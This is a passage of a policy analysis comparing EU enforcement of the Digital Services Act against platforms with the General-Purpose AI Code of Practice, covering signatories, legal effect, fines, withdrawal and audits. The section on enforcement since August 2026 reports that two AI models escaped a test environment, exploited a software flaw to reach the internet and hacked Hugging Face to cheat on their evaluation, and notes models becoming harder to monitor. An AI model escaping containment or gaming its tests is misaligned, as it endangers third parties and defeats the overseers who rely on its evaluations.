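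National authorities have similar problems. EU DisinfoLab reports that during the Spanish campaign, the country's Digital Services Coordinator lacked the powers to press platforms to act. National authorities that do have powers and staff can help. The Commission drew on complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators in its case on scam advertisements.

The DSA funds supervision through an annual fee that very large platforms pay to the Commission. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions that set the fee for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but it provisionally kept their effects in place, so the Commission did not immediately lose the money. Staffing also cannot explain why the Commission made progress on addictive design and scams while the disinformation cases stayed open. Limited staff would force it to set priorities, and it appears to have put other subjects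 first. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) reviews a period in which children's safety and addictive design were the main subjects.

The difficulty of proof explains more. An official can test X's advertising library by running a search, but to show that Community Notes is inadequate, the Commission has to establish what risk disinformation creates on X, what the notes do to reduce it, and why that is not enough. Even a good estimate of how many popular posts are misleading would settle only part of this.

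The X case fits this explanation well because the Commission separated the three subjects it could test most directly and finished them first. The scam findings show that a systemic risk can be proved, but fraud is easier to measure because victims lose money and nobody claims a right to publish a fake investment offer.

The Commission can reply that its transparency cases will help it bring harder ones. When it accepted X's plan, it said that better data access would help researchers monitor systemic risks on the platform. This order is sensible, but it makes the harder cases depend on cooperation from the companies under investigation. EU DisinfoLab reports that slow regulators and resistance from platforms have stalled data requests made under the DSA by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group.

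Freedom of expression limits what the Commission can demand, even when it has good evidence. Most disinformation is lawful, so an order to suppress particular claims could be challenged in court. American critics regard the DSA as a system of censorship. The House Judiciary Committee (2025), for example, argued that arbitrators under the Act have an incentive to heed regulators' "censorship demands".

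The Commission answers that the Act protects users and supports independent research, as its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said when it fined X. The fine supports her claim, because none of the three breaches required the Commission to judge whether a post was true. A decision on disinformation would be harder to defend this way. The Commission would have to focus on how a platform recommends, labels and pays for content, and show that its remedy did not amount to an order to remove lawful posts.

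Pressure from Washington is the fourth explanation. On 24 September 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in court. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said the US government would "not tolerate" regulatory overreach against American companies. The EU was negotiating tariffs with the same government. Zenner and Koomen describe the Commission as caught between enforcing its rules and "courting the governments" whose companies it regulates.

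Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens. He also said that the Commission was enforcing them objectively and did not expect the X case to affect trade talks. The Commission's actions partly support his account, since it fined X and issued findings against Meta while Donald Trump was president.

The dates also make American pressure less likely to be the main cause. The disinformation part of the X case had been open for 13 months when Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the Commission had already left it out of the preliminary findings of July 2024. American pressure does not easily explain why there is no known decision on elections in the case against TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese. It may still have delayed the fine on X, because most of the 14 months between X's reply and the decision came after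 Trump took office. But X was also changing its corporate structure in those months, and the Commission had to work out which companies to hold responsible.

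## The code for general-purpose AI models

Like the disinformation code, the AI code consists of commitments with measures listed under them, and companies choose whether to sign. Its purpose is narrower, because the AI Act already sets out what providers of general-purpose AI models must do and the code describes one way to do it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its July 2025 guidelines for these providers lists the duties. Every provider must:

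- keep technical documentation on the model and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. If a model poses systemic risk, as defined in the AI Act, its provider must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The testing must include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

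As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes systemic risk at 100 times that amount. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company may also have duties for a model it never sells, because the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU.

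### Who drafted it

Independent experts wrote the AI code, whereas the companies had written both versions of the disinformation code. Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that nearly 1,000 participants took part in the process. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and managing it within companies.

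Article 56 of the AI Act required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the experts missed that deadline, and the Commission published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August. If the code had not been finished by then, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have set common rules itself through an implementing act, a binding measure adopted under powers that a law gives it. That possibility probably made the code more attractive to companies that disliked parts of it, since they could decline to sign a code but would have had to obey common rules.

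When the code came out, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen urged companies to sign it. She described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported. Her description fits the consultation better than the drafting, because the companies commented on a text that others controlled.

### What the three chapters require

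A company can sign all three chapters or only some of them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, explains which providers each chapter is for.

| Chapter | For whom | What it helps a provider to do | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers, with exemptions for some open-source models | Document the model on a standard form | 53 |
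| Copyright | All providers | Put a copyright policy in place | 53 |
| Safety and Security | Providers of models with systemic risk | Assess and manage that risk | 55 |

The Transparency chapter is the simplest. It comes with a Model Documentation Form, on which a provider records the information the Act requires, including the model's architecture, how it was trained and tested, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. The AI Office can ask for all of this, while companies that build on the model get a shorter version about its intended tasks and how to integrate it.

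Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters and do not charge for the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. The Commission has a separate template for the summary.

The Copyright chapter deals mainly with material that companies collect to train their models. Under EU law, rightsholders can reserve their rights by declaring that others may not use their works for automated analysis. A provider's copyright policy must explain how the provider will use state-of-the-art technology to detect and respect these reservations.

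Only a few companies need the Safety and Security chapter. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will manage systemic risk across its models. Before placing a new model on the market, it gives the AI Office a Model Report on the risks it found and what it did about them. Other commitments include cybersecurity and defining who in the company is responsible for which risks.

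The provider has to find out whether it belongs to this group, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. It can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it.

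A company without such a model may still sign the Safety and Security chapter, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the code says the company must then name the models it will apply the chapter to.

### What a signature does in law

Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces, providers of models with systemic risk "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested to help companies apply EU law. Article 53(4) contains the corresponding rule for the duties of all providers. Under these provisions, a provider can show compliance in three ways.

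| What the provider follows | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| The AI code | It may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists |
| A harmonised standard | It has a presumption of conformity for the duties that the standard covers |
| Its own measures | It must show that they are adequate, and the Commission assesses them |

Signing the code gives no presumption of conformity because the Act reserves that for harmonised standards. The Commission also said in its July 2025 guidelines that signing will not provide this presumption, according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

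Suppose the AI Office thinks a signatory did too little testing of whether its model could help with cyberattacks. The company can point to the tests it ran under the code, and the Office will probably start from the code when it judges them. But the Office can find a breach of Article 55 without first rebutting a presumption in the company's favour. This rule also makes practical sense because a company can sign the code in a day, before it has carried out any of the measures, so its signature alone is little evidence of how it manages risk.

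The Commission's page on the code gives a more generous impression. It says that signatories "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code", with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other providers. This is compatible with the law, but "adhering" means that a company must follow the code as well as sign it.

Until July 2026 the Commission could have given the code a stronger status. Under the earlier text of Article 56(6), on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" within the EU. The Act did not explain what this would mean for a company that had not signed. General validity could have made the code a common standard for all providers, or only confirmed that signatories anywhere in the EU could rely on it.

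The July 2026 amendment removed this option. Its recital 41, on EUR-Lex, explains that codes of practice have only limited legal effect, so they do not need approval by an implementing act. The legislators also wanted to reduce the number of additional rules the Commission could adopt.

The amendment left a small inconsistency, because it removed the procedure for approving codes but Article 55(2) still mentions providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code. According to the recital, providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, which is the sensible reading. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board had already confirmed by 1 August 2025 that the AI code was adequate.

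The Board also lost some influence. It used to assess the codes with the AI Office, but now the Commission assesses them and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission and the Board must still monitor whether participants achieve the code's objectives. The amendment did not change the Commission's separate power to set common rules if it finds a code inadequate, so a later negative assessment could arguably still lead to binding rules.

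### How the code affects fines

Breaking a commitment in the AI code is not in itself a ground for a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds, each of which requires the provider to have acted intentionally or negligently:

- It broke a relevant provision of the AI Act.
- It failed to answer a request for information or documents, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
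- It did not carry out a measure that the Commission had requested.
- It refused the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for any company with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with turnover of €50 million, the maximum would be 30% of turnover, although the fine must be proportionate.

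The Commission must take into account a provider's commitments under a code of practice when it sets a fine. Article 101 does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the amount. According to PYMNTS, the guidelines state that the AI Office may take them into account "favourably", and Bertuzzi reported that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

A lower fine makes sense for a company that followed the code carefully but misjudged a difficult risk, though it would be harder to justify for one that signed and then ignored its commitments. Article 101 mentions commitments that a provider has "made", without requiring that it kept them, so the Commission will have to decide how to treat such a company. It could reasonably regard the signature as evidence that the company knew what good practice required.

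### Who has signed

The first list of signatories had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two prominent Chinese developers, were not on the list.

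xAI, the company behind the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

An earlier version of the European Commission page listed 28 signatories. The later list omits eight small organisations: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. It adds one name, AI Studio Delta.

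The Commission's page does not explain these changes. The eight may have withdrawn, closed, changed their names or turned out not to provide general-purpose models. The Commission publishes a signatory's name only if the signatory agrees, so an organisation could disappear from the list without leaving the code. All the large companies on the earlier list were still listed in September 2026.

Meta is the most important company known to have refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal in July 2025, at about the time the Commission published its guidelines, which the marketing news site PPC Land dates to 18 July. He said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act.

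Kaplan's second objection is serious, because a code meant to explain legal duties should not add to them. But Meta has no legal duty to follow any measure that goes further than the Act, and it can ask the Commission to accept its own measures as adequate. His point about uncertainty is a weaker reason for staying out of the code, because a company that relies on its own measures has to persuade the Commission that they are good enough, without a text that the Commission has already found adequate.

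The US government criticised the code for a different reason. Bertuzzi reported that it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could refuse, although doing so has disadvantages.

### What refusing or leaving costs

A company that does not sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore still end up explaining, item by item, where its practice differs from the code. In this respect the AI code is already a benchmark for companies that have not signed it.

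Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's life. The Commission explains that it knows less about how they comply. For signatories, it says it will focus on whether they adhere to the code.

These differences are mostly procedural, but they could matter to a company that releases a new model every few months, since each request takes up engineers' and lawyers' time and might delay a release.

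The European Commission says in its answers on signing the code that a signatory "may withdraw their signature to the Code at any time". It does not mention a notice period, a duty to give reasons or a penalty in that answer. A company that withdrew would keep all its duties under the Act and would have to demonstrate compliance another way, as Meta does.

A provider can opt out of individual chapters of the code, but it can then no longer use the code to demonstrate compliance with the duties those chapters cover. Signatories of the disinformation code can drop a single commitment or measure, but the Commission mentions no such option in its answers on the general-purpose AI code. A company that objected only to the rules on external testing would thus have to accept the whole Safety and Security chapter or opt out of it.

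Updates may give signatories another way to leave the code. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years, which means by July 2027, and will invite signatories to sign any new version, which a company could decline to do. The Commission has not explained whether such a company could continue to rely on the old version, but it would be hard to argue that an outdated text on safety still described adequate practice.

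The Commission was lenient with signatories at first. In its answers to questions about signing the code, it said the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat incomplete implementation immediately after signing as a broken commitment, and gave the work on cybersecurity as an example. In its answers about the guidelines, it said the Office would not treat incomplete implementation as a broken commitment at all in the year from August 2025. The Commission promised to enforce full compliance from 2 August 2026, including through fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

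Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss questions about the code and help companies apply it consistently.

### Who can check the promises

The AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to undergo the yearly independent audit that the DSA requires of very large platforms. Outside checks come from the Commission and from evaluators whom signatories bring in under the code.

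Under the Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model, and when the signatory searched early enough but could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

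These evaluators test models, whereas DSA auditors check whether a company has met each of its obligations. An evaluator might, for example, try to get a model to plan a cyberattack and report how far it got. An external evaluation can therefore give better evidence about the model than an audit can, but it does not show whether the company reported its incidents or kept its other promises. The company also selects the evaluators and decides, at least at first, whether an exception applies.

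Part of the checking takes place inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, on who is responsible for systemic risk. A signatory has to assign four responsibilities:

- risk oversight;
- risk ownership;
- risk support and monitoring;
- risk assurance.

In other industries, the manager whose decisions create a risk usually owns it, and others, such as internal auditors, provide assurance by checking independently whether the controls work. The separation is useful because a team about to launch a model should not be the only judge of whether the launch is safe. The signatory must describe the arrangement in its Framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

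The study was needed because the wording leaves room for interpretation. It identifies the measure on the four responsibilities as the one that most needs clarifying, and offers a detailed checklist. The checklist may also help the AI Office, which could ask a company who is responsible for assurance and what that person did before the last release. But a company that relies on internal assurance is still checking itself, however well it organises the process.

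The public sees less of this than the AI Office does, because the chapter requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. There is good reason for secrecy, since a full report might help attackers get around a model's protections. But researchers cannot compare the companies' promises with their results without seeing both.

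The Commission has considerably stronger powers than an evaluator. It can demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and ask a provider to take measures. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) also mentions model recalls. A company that gives the Commission a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks its main duties, so it has a strong reason to answer accurately.

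Under Article 89(2) of the AI Act, a company that has built an AI system on someone else's model can complain to the European Commission if it thinks the model's provider has broken the Act. The Commission has opened a channel for these complaints, which can concern missing documentation as well as poor risk management. Such companies may notice faults that a regulator would miss, though many will hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on.

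### Enforcement since August 2026

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was more complicated than its title, "simple request for information", suggested.

In Mätzler's reading, the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose and pose systemic risk, prepared the documentation, and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose law firm represents such providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

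His description suggests that the code shapes the questions the AI Office asks, even of companies that have not signed it. Those companies must comply with the Act but need not follow the code's chapters. Still, if the AI Office organises its questions by chapter, they will find it easier to answer in the same order.

The AI Office also launched a tool for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. An employee can reveal that a company skipped a test or omitted a result from its report, which outside evaluators are unlikely to discover.

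In the autumn the Commission turned to specific incidents. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes the best known. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this to cheat on their own evaluation.

By late November the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. The Commission wanted to know:

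- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices.

It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This question matters for the code because a signatory that cannot follow what its model is doing will struggle to report the risk reliably to the AI Office.

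OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the entire code, but they still faced questions. The Commission never promised that signing would prevent this; it told signatories only that companies that had not signed might receive more requests. General commitments also need follow-up after an incident, because investigators need to know why containment failed, and a Framework written in advance can only describe how the company intends to contain a model.

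In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement of the Act and the code. They wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

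The letter's signatories are right about the gap, because the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model but does not require it to evaluate every one. In many cases, the provider's own account may be all the Commission has. Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI, but the dependence on self-declaration follows from the Act.

Stan reports that the unit responsible for verification had 36 staff when the powers began. This might be enough to follow a few companies closely, but the models change every few months and the companies employ far more specialists. Under the July 2026 amendment, the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but only within the normal EU budget procedure, so the amendment does not guarantee any particular number of posts.

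The same amendment gave the Office more work by making it the only authority that supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot. The amendment lets the Office recover the cost of this work from companies that have broken the rules, but the Office must first pay for the investigation and find a breach.

### ChatGPT under both laws

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (2026). Google and Microsoft already had duties under both the DSA and the AI Act, since each has a very large search engine and its own AI models.

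The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". They argued in 2023 that ChatGPT would fit this definition once it could use the web. The Commission and OpenAI have treated ChatGPT as a search engine for the DSA's general duties since 2024.

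The DSA's risk assessments and yearly audits will therefore cover ChatGPT's search function but not the underlying models themselves. If ChatGPT gives users false information about how to vote, the DSA is the main law that applies. A model's ability to plan and carry out a cyberattack falls mainly under Article 55 of the AI Act, even if nobody uses the search function to do it.

Many cases will be less clear, and the July 2026 amendment contains some rules for them. The AI Office supervises AI systems that are very large platforms or search engines, or form part of one. According to recital 32, an examination of such a system starts with the risk assessment, remedies and audit that the DSA requires. The AI Office can still act afterwards if the system breaks the AI Act. The authorities must also coordinate their penalties so that they do not penalise a company excessively for the same conduct.

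The recital also bars the authorities from using information they obtained under one law to enforce the other unless the company agrees. Suppose OpenAI gave the Commission internal test results during a DSA investigation into ChatGPT that revealed a dangerous ability in the model. The AI Office would need OpenAI's consent to use those results in a case under the AI Act, or it would have to request them again under its own powers.

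## How far the platform precedents apply to the AI code

Few authors have compared the AI code with the disinformation code directly. *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) makes a broader comparison, though it accepts that the analogy is far from perfect. It argues that self-regulation by social media companies did not always work, that new laws followed, and that AI regulators can save time by studying both.

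*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, published in March 2025 while experts were still drafting the AI code, treats the 2022 disinformation code as evidence that codes can grow stronger. But it finds a closer precedent in the codes of conduct under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies use GDPR codes to show that they meet existing legal duties, and they can use the AI code the same way. The first disinformation code was not backed by such duties, which is a good reason for caution in applying the platforms' example to the AI code.

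Two research groups consider enforcement more important than the text of a code. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) expect the AI code's success to depend on "political will and institutional capacity". EU DisinfoLab (2026) argues that the disinformation code risked wasting political capital and campaigners' time that DSA enforcement badly needed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text of the AI code's safety chapter and an accompanying statement by the experts who drafted it. In the statement, they ask the Commission for regular reviews, a channel for whistleblowers and far more staff. They do not mention the disinformation code.

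None of these authors puts forward the three arguments below, on exit, audits and fines. They are inferences from the platforms' record.

### Whether AI companies will cut their promises

The argument about exit has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In January 2025, large platforms cut their promises under the disinformation code shortly before those promises gained legal weight.
2. They did so partly because auditors would soon check the promises and the Commission could use the results.
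3. The AI code gained legal weight in a similar way in August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began.
4. AI companies respond to such pressure as platforms do.
5. Signatories will therefore leave the AI code or narrow what they have signed.

The dates support the first premise. The claim about motive is less certain, because legal weight is a documented reason for only some of the cuts, and platforms were most likely to drop costly promises that went beyond existing law.

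The comparison with platforms is weakest for August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking the AI Act, whether or not they had signed the code. An AI company that drops the code's safety chapter must still test its most advanced models, whereas a platform that dropped its promise to work with fact-checkers could stop working with them. According to the European Commission, the AI code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet existing duties.

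If the Commission is right, a company avoids little work by leaving the AI code. Meta has objected that some of the code's measures go well beyond the Act, and the platforms' behaviour suggests that companies would want to avoid any measures that do.

The hate speech code is probably a better precedent for the AI code than the disinformation code. It largely overlaps with existing law, it became subject to audits in January 2025, and all its large signatories stayed in it.

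AI companies have so far behaved more like the signatories of the hate speech code. The platforms made their cuts about five months before the conversion, so a similar retreat from the AI code should have begun in early 2026. The European Commission's September 2026 list of signatories still included all the large companies that had been on it earlier. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July, days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the code. OpenAI's own account cannot show that it complies, but the company would have had little reason to publish one if it were about to leave.

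AI companies could still retreat from their commitments. The platforms revised theirs when the rules gave them an opportunity to do so. AI companies will have a comparable opportunity if the AI Office asks them to sign an updated text after its review, which is due by July 2027.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests that a company might also stay outside the code because it expects the regulator to first pursue signatories that break their commitments. The article also suggests that these signatories may face additional penalties. The Act contains no such penalties, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) states that all sanctions come from the Act itself.

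The European Commission (2025) warned in its guidelines that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information, but it is hard to tell whether they have. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that in August 2026 the Commission questioned only some developers of the most advanced models about security because it had already been in close contact with the others for months. She did not name the companies. Her explanation suggests that cooperating with the Commission matters at least as much as signing the code.

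### Narrowing a promise without leaving

Signatories of the AI code accept whole chapters, so they cannot drop a single measure as LinkedIn or Google did from the disinformation code. But much of the safety chapter depends on the Framework that each company writes for itself. In it, the company defines risk tiers, which are levels of capability at which a model becomes more dangerous, and explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable.

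A company may revise its Framework and remain a signatory of the whole chapter, even if the revision changes its promise considerably. For example, it could originally promise not to release a model that could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and later decide that such a release is acceptable if it monitors users closely.

The chapter limits such changes. The Framework must remain "state-of-the-art", and the company must record how and why it changed the text and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, so the Office could object. The public might not notice, because companies have to publish summaries at most. The platforms' subscription documents were public, so campaigners could count the measures that platforms dropped. They may be unable to do the same for AI companies, so a retreat from the AI code could be harder to see, even if no company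 leaves.

### A provider that leaves the safety chapter

The European Commission lets signatories withdraw at any time and lets providers opt out of chapters. A company with one of the most advanced models that has signed all three chapters could therefore presumably leave the Safety and Security chapter and keep the other two. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

| Subject | As a signatory of the chapter | After leaving it |
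|---|---|---|
| Testing | Its own tests and, with some exceptions, tests by independent evaluators | Its own tests, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | First report within five days | Report "without undue delay" |
| Reports on risk | A Model Report for each new model, with updates at least every six months for its most capable models in most cases | No fixed format or interval, but the Commission expects it to report on its own initiative |
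| Showing compliance | It may rely on the chapter | It must explain why its own measures are adequate |
| Fines | The Commission may reduce a fine if the company carried out its commitments | It can no longer earn this reduction through the safety chapter |

The company would still have to meet every duty the AI Act imposes for such a model, as the European Commission explains, and would have to tell the AI Office what it does instead of following the chapter.

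The company would save some money and staff time. It would no longer have to search for outside evaluators before a release, or give independent evaluators free access to its models afterward, including, if necessary, a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, and the company would no longer be bound by that promise.

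If a company left the code and its model then broke out of a test environment and attacked another firm's computers, the company would still have to report the attack, because the Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. But it would no longer be bound by the code's deadline, which requires signatories to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved. If it waited three weeks, it could argue that this was not an undue delay, and the AI Office could answer that the company's competitors had agreed to report within five days.

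A company that left the AI code would gain room to argue about its duties, whereas Twitter escaped some of its promises entirely. It would lose the use of a text that the Commission has already found adequate. This loss is smaller than *The AI Act's GPAI Code* and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) imply. Both state that the code gives signatories a presumption of conformity, but the Commission's guidelines reserve that for harmonised standards.

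### What yearly audits would add

The platforms' experience suggests what might happen if the EU required yearly independent audits of AI companies too:

1. Auditors under the DSA reach firm conclusions on precise promises more readily than on vague ones.
2. The AI code contains both kinds of promise.
3. Some companies drop promises that they expect to be difficult to audit.
4. Yearly audits would therefore produce clear results only on the AI code's precise measures, and would give signatories a reason to leave.

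The DSA audits offer qualified support for the first premise. Auditors added comments or reached no conclusion much more often on the broad duty to reduce systemic risks than on other duties. But eight audits of a fairly concrete duty on labelling commercial posts used very different tests, so a precise rule does not guarantee consistent audits. The third premise rests mainly on LinkedIn's complaints about audits.

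Measure 9.3 of the safety chapter, on reporting serious incidents, is a useful test case because it is one of the most precise promises in the code.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

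The deadline runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement. Until the incident is resolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

An auditor could usually tell whether a company reported incidents on time by asking for its list of incidents, using internal messages to establish when staff first learned of each one, and comparing those dates with the reports. If engineers discussed a breach on 1 March and the company reported it on 10 March, it missed the five-day deadline unless it could point to exceptional circumstances.

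The list itself is harder to check. The chapter's deadlines apply only to serious incidents, not to "near misses" that could have become serious incidents. A company could therefore meet every deadline by classifying doubtful cases as near misses. To detect this, the auditor would have to search security logs, interview staff and judge borderline cases. Even so, auditors already do similar work when they look for missing entries in a company's accounts.

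Measure 4.1, on deciding whether risks are acceptable, would be much harder to audit. An auditor could confirm that the company had defined measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model had not reached, and had applied them before the release. It could also check that the company had not gone ahead when its own criteria required it to stop. But the measure also requires an "appropriate" safety margin, and an accounting firm is poorly placed to judge how wide that margin should be.

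The auditor would have slightly more guidance than under the disinformation code, because the safety chapter defines "appropriate" partly by reference to best practice among providers and the state of the art. An auditor could compare a company's safety margin with those of its competitors, if it had access to them. This would help little if all the companies had set their margins too low.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, identifies the same problem for the regulator. Companies decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but they do not have to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public classification of such choices that would make them visible without dictating how companies decide. It would also help auditors, who could at least see which choices a company had made and ask it to defend them.

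### Proposals for audits and objections to them

The first draft of the AI code went further on external testing than the final text. The Decoder reported that it asked for independent experts, such as the AI Office and outside evaluators, to test models before release, which could include reviewing the evidence the company had collected. Industry groups objected. When the third draft came out in March 2025, some still called its external risk assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May. The final text keeps external testing but allows exceptions.

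*The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggested a separate code on risk, with independent audits for high-risk models and self-assessment under the regulator's supervision for the rest. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) explains that internal audits are not enough because they are not independent and depend on the company's goodwill. It recommends that the law give auditors access to proprietary information about the model and its data, and a way to report their findings to the public.

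According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the outside experts who already test models may hesitate to publish unwelcome results because they need a developer's cooperation to see its next model. In other industries, mandatory audits, standard contracts and public oversight reduce this pressure.

A simpler option would build on the code's existing text. Measure 1.3 requires each signatory to assess its Framework at least once a year after a release. The signatory must list and explain any occasions when it did not follow the Framework. An outside auditor could check that this list is complete. The chapter already mentions external assurance "as appropriate", so this change would be fairly small. No known published proposal takes this form.

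The practical objections to yearly audits are serious:

- There are few qualified assessors. The Commission expects that external evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first.
- A yearly audit may come too late. If a company releases a new model every few months, the auditor may be reporting on one that hardly anyone still uses.
- Auditors would need access to some of the most sensitive information in the industry, and each additional person with access makes a leak or theft more likely.
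- An auditor would have very few possible clients. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties it covers, so losing one client could cost an auditing firm a large part of its business.

The small number of companies is also a reason for the AI Office to do the checking itself. The organisers of the open letter that Uuk summarises want the EU to build the capacity for this. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Public inspectors would not depend on the companies for fees, but the AI Office would need far more staff. The drafters of the safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act. The unit responsible for verification had 36 when enforcement began.

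Whether audits would drive signatories away depends mainly on whether the code or the AI Act required them. If only the code did, a company could avoid audits by leaving, and companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave. If the Act did, as the DSA does for platforms, companies would be audited whether or not they signed. Auditors would still check additional commitments only for signatories, but the code mostly describes how to comply with the law, so audits of signatories and non-signatories would differ much less than under the disinformation code.

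### Fining a company outside the code

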